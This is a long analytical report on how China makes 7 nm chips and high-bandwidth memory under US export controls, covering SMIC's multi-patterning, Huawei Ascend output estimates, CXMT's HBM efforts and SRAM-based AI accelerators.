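SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since at least 2022, without waiting for a Chinese EUV machine. It prints them with ASML's immersion DUV scanners, many of which Chinese fabs could buy legally. TSMC had made 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, so the industry already knew the method worked. It was less clear how far SMIC could advance the method under export controls, or how many working chips it would get.

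### How a fab prints lines finer than its scanner can

Chipmakers describe a dense pattern by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. An immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch down to about 80 nm in one exposure. The densest layers of a 7 nm chip have a pitch of about 40 nm or less, so the fab must combine several coarser steps, a technique called multi-patterning.

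In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches one set of lines, then prints and etches a second set in the gaps, which halves the pitch. It can add a third or fourth set, and Chinese research groups have considered six masks for a single layer at 5 nm, according to SemiWiki. But each set has to line up with the last. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the second set lands 3 nm too far left, the gaps come out at 17 and 23 nm, and wires on either side of a narrow gap may touch. ASML reduced this misalignment, called overlay error, from 3 nm on its 2010 immersion scanner to 1.4 nm on the later NXT:2000i, according to Raaijmakers in the Dutch magazine Bits&Chips.

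Self-aligned double patterning avoids printing the lines twice:

1. The scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch, and an etching machine turns them into narrow ridges.
2. A deposition machine covers the ridges with a film of even thickness.
3. An etching machine strips the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it on the two sides of each ridge.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls of film now stand where each ridge was, so the pitch is 40 nm, and the walls serve as a stencil for the layer below.
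5. The scanner prints a further mask that marks where the circuit needs breaks in the lines, and an etching machine cuts them.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new ridges. SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, appears to make its transistor channels this way, starting from a pitch of 128 nm and halving it to 64 and then 32 nm.

The scanner works only at the start and the end of this sequence. In between, the thickness of a film sets the spacing of the lines, so the deposition machine has to be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre and the etching machine has to cut straight down. The fab also needs more inspection, because an early fault carries through to every later step. Multi-patterning substitutes more etching, deposition and inspection for a better scanner, and most leading suppliers of the tools for these steps are American or Japanese.

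### What the extra steps cost

A 7 nm process without EUV needs roughly 19 multi-patterning masks for its densest layers, while a TSMC process that uses some EUV needs about 10, according to a comparison cited by Tom's Hardware. Each mask requires its own exposure and etching, so each wafer spends longer in the fab and uses more machine time.

Small losses also add up. If a process has 100 extra steps and each one spares 99.9% of the chips, about 90% survive them all. The size of the chip matters even more, because a single defect can ruin it and a large chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall evenly across the wafer:

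yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² chip would have a yield of 12%. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator contains two dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 mm² each, for which the formula gives a yield of 18%. The formula gives 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield.

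SMIC does not publish its yields. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost applies to each wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, a working SMIC chip would cost almost six times as much as TSMC's at a 20% yield (1.45 × 80 ÷ 20). But the estimate comes from a press report of March 2025, months before phones with N+3 chips went on sale. Later teardowns, in which analysts take a product apart and examine its chips, can't reveal the yield either, because finished phones contain only chips that worked.

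### From a mining chip to the Kirin 9030

SMIC's first known 7 nm product was a cryptocurrency-mining chip made on a process called N+1. It was on sale by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Mining chips are an easier first product because they lack the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs. In *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, the teardown company TechInsights confirmed that the features were small enough to count as 7 nm, but cautioned that you can't tell from a finished chip which machines made it.

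Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, launched in August 2023, used a processor made with N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm process. The October 2022 controls were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to processes older than 14 nm, but SMIC moved forward instead. The phone is an imperfect test of those controls, however, because SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020.

The Kirin 9030, in Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025, is a better test. SMIC made it on N+3, with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools, according to 3DTested, a hardware site. Ahmad, Wagner and colleagues at SemiAnalysis later cut one open. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared it with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's 6 nm process, N6. The layers of their SMIC chip show where multi-patterning was necessary:

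| Part of the chip | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins (the upright channels) | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next two wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Some higher wiring layers | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

TSMC's chip needed only double patterning in its lowest wiring layer. In SMIC's chip, the lines in that layer alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which is consistent with quadruple patterning.

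The Ascend accelerators are weaker evidence of what SMIC can do, because Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of the controls. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors and South Korean memory. The Ascend 950, in production since early 2026, should depend much more on SMIC, and Epoch AI believes the chip uses SMIC's N+3 process.

### Whether China has a 5 nm process

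Some reports describe N+3 as 5 nm technology. One of them, WhatPSU's *SMIC Achieves Volume Production of 5nm-Class N+3 Node Without EUV Lithography*, relies on measurements by TechInsights. But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that remains "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* concludes from the same results that N+3 is closest to an improved 7 nm process.

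The answer depends partly on the measurement. Transistor density is a fairer measure than the pitch of the lowest wiring layer, because that layer only connects transistors within a small block of circuitry. By wiring pitch, N+3 even looks better than Intel's newest process, which has shipped with a pitch of 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner calculated density from the dimensions of standard building blocks called cells. With similar layouts, density rises as the product of cell height and gate pitch (the spacing of the transistors' switches) falls.

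| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 |

SMIC's N+3 reaches about 82% of the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, and only the projected N+4 would match it. SMIC achieved N+3's density without EUV by printing finer lines and by saving space in the design. For example, it places electrical contacts directly on top of the active transistor, which TSMC's N6 does not do.

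The Kirin does worst on the third measure, speed and power use. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster at integer arithmetic than Huawei's best core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that difference is due to Apple's design rather than SMIC's process. According to the published measurements, China has a dense 7 nm process in commercial production but doesn't yet have one that matches 5 nm.

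### How many wafers the scanners could expose

*The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners ASML shipped to Chinese buyers in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. ASML shipped 129 of these machines worldwide that year. Each can process at least 275 wafers an hour, so one running continuously would make at least 2.4 million exposures a year (275 × 24 × 365).

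They do not say how many immersion exposures each wafer needs. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents the complete mask set for N+3, but only paying customers can see the figures. A usable number comes from a 2014 forecast by Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and technology chief. He expected a 7 nm chip to need 34 immersion steps, or nine steps with EUV, according to a news report reposted in the forum thread *[ASML] Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*.

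The sum is then:

- 90 machines × 2.4 million exposures = 216 million exposures a year
- 216 million ÷ 34 exposures per wafer ≈ 6.4 million wafers a year

Van den Brink was promoting EUV at the time, so he had a reason to make immersion look laborious. But N+3 uses more multi-patterning than a basic 7 nm process. Fedasiuk and Torres say a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, many of which can run on simpler scanners. If all 80 needed an immersion machine, and the machines ran only half the time, the estimate would be about 1.4 million wafers. "Several million" is therefore plausible, though not certain, if the machines are in good running order.

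SMIC's actual capacity is much smaller. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 60,000 a month, or 720,000 a year, SMIC would need about 10 scanners running at full speed if each wafer took 34 exposures. Even if each wafer took 80 exposures and the scanners ran half as much, it would need 48. Chinese fabs bought enough machines in a single year to cover either case.

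### Why so few wafers become AI chips

Most of China's immersion scanners are used for other chips, which helps explain why IAPS estimates that China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American firms in 2026, even though the scanners could process millions of wafers. Chinese fabs also use them for older kinds of chips, and the memory maker CXMT needs them for its densest memory because it also has no EUV machines. CXMT should be starting about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

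To add capacity, SMIC also needs enough etching, deposition and inspection machines to handle the additional steps, and their American makers withdrew support from advanced Chinese fabs in 2022. Shortages of these machines may help explain why SMIC has so much less advanced capacity than its scanner count would allow, but no public estimate shows which machine is the bottleneck.

Low yields then reduce the number of usable chips. A wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950 dies. At the 35% yield in the earlier example, 50 would work, enough for 25 accelerators. The same wafer would hold about 80 dies for the older 910C, of which 14 would work, enough for seven accelerators. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC devoted a relatively small share of its advanced capacity to Ascends, because phone processors are smaller and easier to make.

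Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 1.07 million would be 950s and 430,000 would be 910Cs. At the example yields, they would take about 104,000 wafers if SMIC made every die. That is about a seventh of a year's output at 60,000 wafers a month, and SMIC could probably spare that many. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcer part in 2026, and Huawei has designed one version of the 950 to work without it.

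Much of Huawei's Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 used dies made by TSMC, so counting finished Ascend chips from those years overstates what SMIC could make. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, making 2026 the first year in which Ascend production depends mainly on Chinese fabs for its processors.

The estimates of output use different yardsticks:

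| Source | Period | Output | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 2026 | 1–2% of US firms' AI chips | Chips made in China |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | All Ascends, including those with foreign parts |
| Epoch AI | 2026–2028 | Around 1% of Nvidia's computing power | Ascends with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only |
| CFR | 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's computing power | A generous case of 2 million Huawei chips |
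| CFR | 2027 | 2% of Nvidia's computing power | A generous case of 4 million Huawei chips |

The first two estimates are closer than they look. IAPS compares China with all American firms, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. About 510,000 of Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends would also use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The remaining 990,000 would have the computing power of roughly 500,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 2% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The other estimates come from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where McGuire works, on a page that argues for keeping the controls. But CFR chose high production figures for Huawei, which makes its result more persuasive.

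Huawei's share could shrink in 2027 even if its output doubles, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In September 2026, Huawei announced that its next accelerators, the Ascend 960DT and 960PR, would arrive in the first and third quarters of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The training version is three quarters ahead of schedule, but Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Launching earlier does not increase Huawei's memory supply or the number of wafers SMIC can produce.

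The equipment controls explain only part of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia will sell about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, and each has about seven times the computing power. Nvidia's B300 has roughly twice the silicon area of the Ascend 950, which Huawei kept small to protect its yield, and TSMC's 5 nm-class process fits about 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Area and density together account for a factor of about 2.4 in computing power per chip, and the remaining factor of about 2.9 comes from circuit design, clock speed and power, which depend on Nvidia's engineers as well as on the fab.

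### Joining weaker chips into one system

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so they can work together on one model. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 GPUs in a single rack. Figures from Epoch AI imply that a 910C has a little under 80% of an H100's computing power, so the whole system has the theoretical computing power of about 300 H100s.

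CloudMatrix contains 768 large processor dies, compared with 144 in Nvidia's rack, and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 576. Huawei is therefore making up for a shortage of good chips with a design that uses a lot of high-bandwidth memory, the component it finds hardest to get.

Huawei also needs optical links between racks, while Nvidia's GPUs sit close enough together to use copper cables. Optical links require light-emitting modules that use power, take up space and sometimes fail. Each Ascend can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others, less than half the rate of a Blackwell GPU. But every chip in CloudMatrix can send at its full rate at the same time, which is an engineering achievement across 16 racks.

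Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips but can't offer the same guarantee, because messages between distant chips will have to pass through shared links that may become congested. Epoch AI thinks this could suit "mixture of experts" models, whose parts can sit on different chips and exchange very short messages. Other workloads may leave many chips waiting for data. Software is another obstacle. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

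CloudMatrix shows that a country with weaker chips can still build powerful AI systems by combining many of them, if it accepts higher costs. But if Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascends, their total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, however they are grouped.

### A line drawn above a useful machine

American officials tried to stop SMIC from reaching 7 nm when they put the company on the Entity List in December 2020. They told licensing staff to presume denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Only EUV scanners were clearly off limits, because almost no other equipment fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab moving from 14 nm to 10 nm or below can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its machines. Exporters pointed this out, and the Commerce Department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's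 suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

The later rules set technical thresholds that still permitted SMIC's most useful scanners. The overlay threshold of 1.50 nm covers the NXT:2000i but not the older NXT:1980 series. Patel and colleagues consider the older series "perfectly capable" of 7 nm production and report that even some SMIC fabs may buy it. ASML engineers had already presented an early model for this purpose in a conference paper, *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum et al., 2016).

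Fedasiuk and Torres want lawmakers to control lithography machines based on what the machines can do, instead of what buyers say they will make with them. The overlay threshold already does this, but officials set it too loosely to cover some machines that can make 7 nm chips. A stricter threshold would have covered ASML's 1980-series machines, but it would also have hurt ASML and Chinese makers of ordinary chips more.

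This case supports the hedge argument but also shows a weakness in equipment controls. The ban on EUV made SMIC's chips more expensive and, along with other controls, reduced the number that SMIC could make. As the argument predicts, this affected phone processors and AI accelerators alike. But SMIC also used the permitted immersion scanners for a mining chip, then for phone processors and then for accelerators. One gap in the equipment controls therefore let through all of them, whereas a gap in the limits on finished chips might have let through a single Nvidia model.

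Ahmad and Wagner also report that the Chinese government has told SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, which makes restrictions on SMIC alone less useful. However, each further improvement will be harder to make with the same scanners. For N+4, SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning in a wiring layer that now needs only double patterning, which would require more masks and leave less room for error. Ahmad and Wagner expect that step to be harder than the last one, but not impossible.

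## When the shortage moved to high-bandwidth memory

SMIC can probably make enough processors for Huawei's 2026 accelerators, but the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that go beside them are harder to get. Chinese firms could buy these stacks from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States until Washington restricted sales in December 2024. HBM, which SMIC does not make, then became the scarcest part of a Chinese accelerator.

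### Why memory speed limits large models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each new token, the processor has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) out of memory. With a single user, this puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To generate each token, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read 70 gigabytes from memory. Nvidia's H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion a second, enough for about 14,000 tokens. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce up to 57 tokens a second, more than the H100.

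Operators raise the total by serving many users at once, because the processor can then read the weights once for all of them. But each conversation needs its own record of earlier tokens, called a key-value cache. For a typical model of this size, the cache grows by about a third of a megabyte per token. After 30,000 tokens it holds about 10 gigabytes, and the processor reads all of it to write the next token. The weights and one such conversation would fill the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100.

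Slow memory affects reasoning models most because they generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 48 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take about three and a half minutes. Training depends less on memory speed because the processor can apply each weight to many tokens at once, but training still needs plenty of memory.

### How DRAM becomes HBM

An HBM stack is fast mainly because it transfers many bits at once. An ordinary memory module exchanges 64 bits at a time with the processor, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation that brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026, exchanges 1,024. Such a wide connection requires thousands of vertical wires through the chips.

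Making high-bandwidth memory starts with wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Each memory cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor built inside a deep, narrow hole. As cells shrink, the holes get narrower, but the capacitors still have to hold enough charge. In advanced DRAM, an etching machine cuts holes less than 40 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, and a deposition machine has to coat the walls evenly all the way down.

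For HBM, the fab also etches through-silicon vias, holes about 5 microns wide and 50 microns deep, and fills them with copper. The wafer is about 775 microns thick, so these holes stop far short of its back. A grinder removes more than 90% of the silicon from the back. A "reveal etch" then removes the last few microns to expose the copper, correcting for any unevenness the grinder left. After a saw cuts the wafer into dies, a bonding machine stacks eight or more of them on a base chip and joins the copper connections, usually with tiny solder bumps.

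Lithography matters less for HBM than for a leading processor. The vias are more than 100 times as wide as the finest lines an immersion scanner can print, so an old scanner can print them. The DRAM cells need immersion scanners and multi-patterning, but EUV is optional at this generation. Micron makes HBM3E on a DRAM process that doesn't use it. The EUV ban therefore does little to stop a Chinese firm from making HBM3E. A control on memory has to target mainly the tools for etching and deposition and the machines that thin and join the dies.

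### What the first rules missed

The October 2022 rule covered memory, but it classified DRAM by half-pitch. Stacking dies leaves the half-pitch unchanged, so a fab could stay on the permitted side of the 18 nm threshold and still make HBM. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that its old definition "did not capture HBM" and that fabs could also pack in more memory by redesigning the cells, without crossing the threshold.

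Its replacement divided the memory in a whole stack by the area the stack covers. A die that stores 0.15 gigabits per square millimetre is well below the new limit of 0.288, but a stack of eight stores 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre, about four times the limit. The test based on the number of vias followed a month later and identifies HBM dies more directly.

The December rule also restricted HBM itself. It covers any memory stack with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre, and the Bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. Because the limit is per square millimetre, a seller can't avoid it by supplying a larger number of smaller stacks. The rule also covers stacks made abroad with American technology,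 including those from the two Korean suppliers, and the Bureau denies licences to Chinese companies by default.

One exception lets American and allied firms send slower stacks, with bandwidth below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, to packaging plants in China. The firms must count what comes back, and if the count is off by more than 1%, they must stop and find out why.

The HBM rule does not apply to stacks already packaged with a processor, because the limits on finished chips cover those. So a Chinese company can receive HBM inside a licensed H20 but cannot import the same stacks to package with a Huawei processor. That fits the Bureau's stated purpose of slowing China's efforts to make its own AI chips.

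### Which HBM tools need a licence

The same package brought more of the machines for stacked memory under country-wide control, but the coverage is uneven:

| Step | Main machines | Country-wide control for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the DRAM cells | Scanners, etching and deposition machines | Only for the more capable ones |
| Etching the vias | Deep silicon etching machines | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | Grinders | No |
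| Revealing the copper | Reveal-etch machines | Yes |
| Stacking the dies | Bonding machines | No |

The thresholds for via etching describe a production machine rather than a laboratory one. At 7 microns a minute, etching a 50-micron via takes about seven minutes, and the depth must vary by less than 2% across the wafer. A machine that etches more slowly or less evenly could still make HBM, but it would produce fewer and worse stacks.

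The Bureau chose a weaker control for the tools that make today's DRAM capacitors, which need no country-wide licence. It put the etching machines, and deposition machines for holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide, in a new category for tools that also have legitimate uses in older production. One deposition entry does apply country-wide, but only for holes at least 200 times as deep as they are wide, which the Bureau associates with future three-dimensional DRAM.

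Grinders and bonders remain in an even lower category, under anti-terrorism controls that don't require a licence for ordinary sales to China, but American suppliers do need one if the machine is going to a fab that makes advanced chips. However, the Bureau treats each building as a separate facility unless it is physically connected to an advanced one, and a memory maker can thin and stack its dies in an unconnected building. An exporter would then have to decide whether stacking counts as making an advanced chip.

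For machines made abroad, the buyer's status matters more. The American rule for buyers marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List covers even grinders and bonders. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the Chinese company with the best chance of making HBM in quantity, has no such mark because it is not on the list.

### CXMT in late 2026

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). It is a newcomer to HBM, where SK Hynix took half of the revenue in the same quarter, Samsung a third and Micron most of the rest.

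In October, two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that the company had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. They said that 20–30% of CXMT's output met specifications, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's. One of them said that the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. By then, Samsung was selling HBM4 and sending customers samples of HBM4E, so CXMT's product trails by at least one generation in name and about two in performance.

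Reports differ on when production began. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, which broke the story, reported that small-scale production was already under way, while one of Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls it risk production, in which a fab runs wafers before it has proved the process, and gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. These accounts are compatible if some count sample runs as production and others don't. None of the reports gives a production volume.

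Part of the yield gap may come from the stacking itself, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If a stack has eight layers, and each succeeds or fails independently:

stack yield = (success rate per layer)⁸

For an eight-layer stack, a yield of 70% then requires each layer to succeed 95.6% of the time, and a yield of 25% requires 84.1%. At the same rates, a 12-layer stack would yield 58% for SK Hynix and 12.5% for CXMT, so taller stacks would widen the gap. But by the same formula, CXMT could catch up quickly, since raising its success rate to 92% per layer would double its eight-layer yield to 51%. The second of its two HBM3E versions includes changes meant to improve yield. Reuters' sources did not say how much of the loss occurs in the DRAM wafers and how much in stacking.

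CXMT has enough wafers. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that it runs three main factories at about 100,000 wafers a month each. Their combined output is close to the forecast of 350,000 a month in total by the end of the year. A wafer holds roughly 500 HBM dies, enough for 62 eight-layer stacks, of which about 15 would work at a 25% yield. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so a million accelerators a year would need 8 million. Making those would take about 43,000 wafers a month, or 12–14% of CXMT's capacity. At SK Hynix's yield, about 15,000 wafers a month would be enough.

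CXMT would have to divert those wafers from a profitable business. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) noted in August that DRAM is scarce and its price has surged. CXMT reported revenue of 269 billion yuan for the first nine months of the year and moved into profit. Every wafer it turns into 15 working stacks is one it can't sell as ordinary memory, although the government wants domestic accelerators and may not leave that choice to the market. The stacks also require machines for vias, thinning and bonding that an ordinary DRAM line lacks.

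Chinese chip designers are so short of memory that they will accept a poor product. Reuters' sources said that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and that CXMT's HBM would cost more than comparable foreign stacks. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their accelerator prices by 20–50% as memory costs have risen.

### A company missing from the list

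Leaving CXMT off the Entity List is a political decision. The Trump administration held off on adding CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to Shepardson (2026), *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. By mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department had added no one to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade. In November 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, urged the department to cut off CXMT's access to American technology.

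The Pentagon has had CXMT on a separate list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties since January 2025. It kept the company there after a review in June 2026, and CXMT has sued to be removed, as Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) reported. Being on that list does not trigger export licence requirements, so it does not affect which tools CXMT can buy.

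CXMT already faces the country-wide controls and the limits on supplying advanced fabs. The MATCH Act, the pending bill on chipmaking equipment, would be the first to restrict the company by name. CNAS's statement in April that the bill would restrict CXMT "for the first time" is true only in that sense. American rules still allow American firms to sell CXMT tools outside the country-wide list for any fab that does not make advanced memory. They also allow foreign firms to sell it many such tools for any fab, subject to their own governments' laws. The tools foreign firms can sell include immersion scanners with looser overlay, capacitor-etching machines, grinders and bonders.

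### How well the hedge carried over

HBM supports the case for the hedge because it came out of the same supply chain. A Chinese memory maker needs deposition, etching and inspection machines from much the same American and Japanese firms that supply SMIC. When officials decided that memory mattered, they already had an agency, a control list and the legal powers they needed, and they added one more etching machine to the list. The Bureau wrote that its new DRAM definition was meant only to prevent workarounds, not to change the existing effect of its controls on fabs, which implies that the old controls already covered many of the relevant fabs.

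Still, equipment controls have to be more than a convenient framework to serve as the promised hedge. For HBM, the Bureau had to rewrite the definition of advanced memory, add the via-etching machine to the controls and restrict HBM itself. CXMT had begun developing HBM3E by 2024, perhaps before the via-etching control existed. Any via-etching machines it installed before the control took effect are still there.

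China's shortage in 2026 is also weak evidence that the equipment controls worked. It began because the United States cut off finished HBM, which is a product control, and supporters of equipment controls consider those less durable. The equipment controls may explain why CXMT has not filled the gap, and Reuters notes that they limit its access to some of the most advanced machines. But CXMT's yield of 20–30% could also reflect inexperience, since this is its first attempt at a product that SK Hynix has been making for more than a decade. If the yield is still that low in 2028, limited access to machines will be a likelier explanation than inexperience.

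The next change in memory is easier to foresee than the last one. To build taller stacks, HBM makers are developing hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder and needs more accurate bonding machines. The December 2024 rule left bonding machines off the country-wide list. For the hedge to cover hybrid bonding, officials would have to add the new machines before Chinese memory makers buy them.

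## AI hardware that may not need a leading-edge factory

Huawei and CXMT are trying to build the same kinds of hardware as Nvidia and SK Hynix with worse tools. Engineers have also built or proposed AI chips that would depend much less on the restricted tools. If one of these could train large models or run them for users at a tolerable cost, the hedge argument's first premise, that useful AI chips depend on a shared set of tools, would no longer hold.

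The candidates are at very different stages of development. American companies already sell chips that keep a whole language model in on-chip memory. A Chinese proposal to bond memory directly onto an older processor exists mainly as a conference talk. Analogue chips, photonic chips and transistors made from films a few atoms thick have so far handled only small problems.

### Chips that hold the whole model

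An ordinary accelerator fetches a model's weights from high-bandwidth memory. The American company Groq's Language Processing Unit (LPU) keeps them in SRAM, memory made of the same transistors as the processor. The weights sit next to the arithmetic circuits, so the chip can read them very quickly. Groq (2024) gives a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes a second for its first generation, about 24 times the H100's. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes how Groq's software also schedules every data movement in advance, both within a chip and between chips. Hundreds of chips can then work on one model without stopping to coordinate.

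Groq's first-generation chip used a 14 nm process, which needs no EUV scanners, and it does not use HBM. Those are the two things Chinese accelerator makers find hardest to get. The chip has also had some commercial success. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology for a reported sum of about $20 billion and hired Groq's founder and core engineers, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

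However, SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. It normally uses six transistors to store a bit, while DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor. Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes, too little for even a small language model.

Cerebras gets around this with its wafer-sized processors. All three generations have the same area, so comparing them shows how much a newer process helps. The first, made at 16 nm in 2019, held 18 gigabytes of SRAM. The second held 40 gigabytes at 7 nm, and the third holds 44 gigabytes at 5 nm. Almost all the gain came before the move to EUV, because SRAM cells have nearly stopped shrinking. Cerebras also builds in spare cores and routes around defects, which would suit a fab with low yields. The EUV ban may therefore hold back a Chinese firm less in this kind of design than in a GPU, although the processor's arithmetic would still be slower and use more power.

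Cerebras needs four wafers to hold a model with 70 billion weights, according to *RPU* (2026). That is consistent with two bytes per weight, or 140 GB in total, and 44 GB of memory per wafer. The company has nevertheless begun serving Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and says it runs nearly seven times as fast as on GPU clouds, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*. At half a byte per weight, that model would need at least 12 wafers. Customers have also trained models on Cerebras systems, which stream the weights in from separate memory.

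Taalas, another start-up, builds the weights of one model into the chip's circuits. Its chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, produces 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Every new model therefore requires a new chip, which Taalas expects to take about two months, according to *Exstill* (2026). TSMC makes the chip on its 6 nm process, which is slightly less dense than SMIC's N+3. A Chinese company could probably copy the approach if it were willing to commit wafers to a model that might be out of date within a year.

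Nvidia uses on-chip memory to supplement high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, and Nvidia puts 256 of these chips in a rack for use alongside its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs can keep the context of long conversations in HBM while the Groq chips do the work that most needs speed. A company with plenty of HBM has little reason to do without it, so we can't infer from Nvidia's choice how far a company without HBM could get.

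### How many 14 nm chips one model needs

Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and Groq's first-generation chip:

- 70 billion weights × 1 byte = 70 gigabytes
- 70 gigabytes ÷ 0.23 gigabytes per chip ≈ 305 chips

That is the minimum for the weights alone. Groq's demonstration of Llama 2 70B with one-byte weights used 576 chips, according to a company engineer quoted in *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU*. Those chips hold 132 gigabytes in total, which leaves 62 for key-value caches, intermediate results and the program. A single H100 can just about hold the same model.

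The 576 chips fill about nine racks and deliver roughly 300 tokens a second to each user, about ten times an H100's rate. At Groq's average of 185 watts per chip, they draw 107 kilowatts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives an energy use of 1–3 joules per token. To match that figure at 107 kilowatts, the system must produce 36,000–107,000 tokens a second, which means serving 120–360 users at once. With a single user, each token would take about 355 joules, so the system makes sense only for a busy service.

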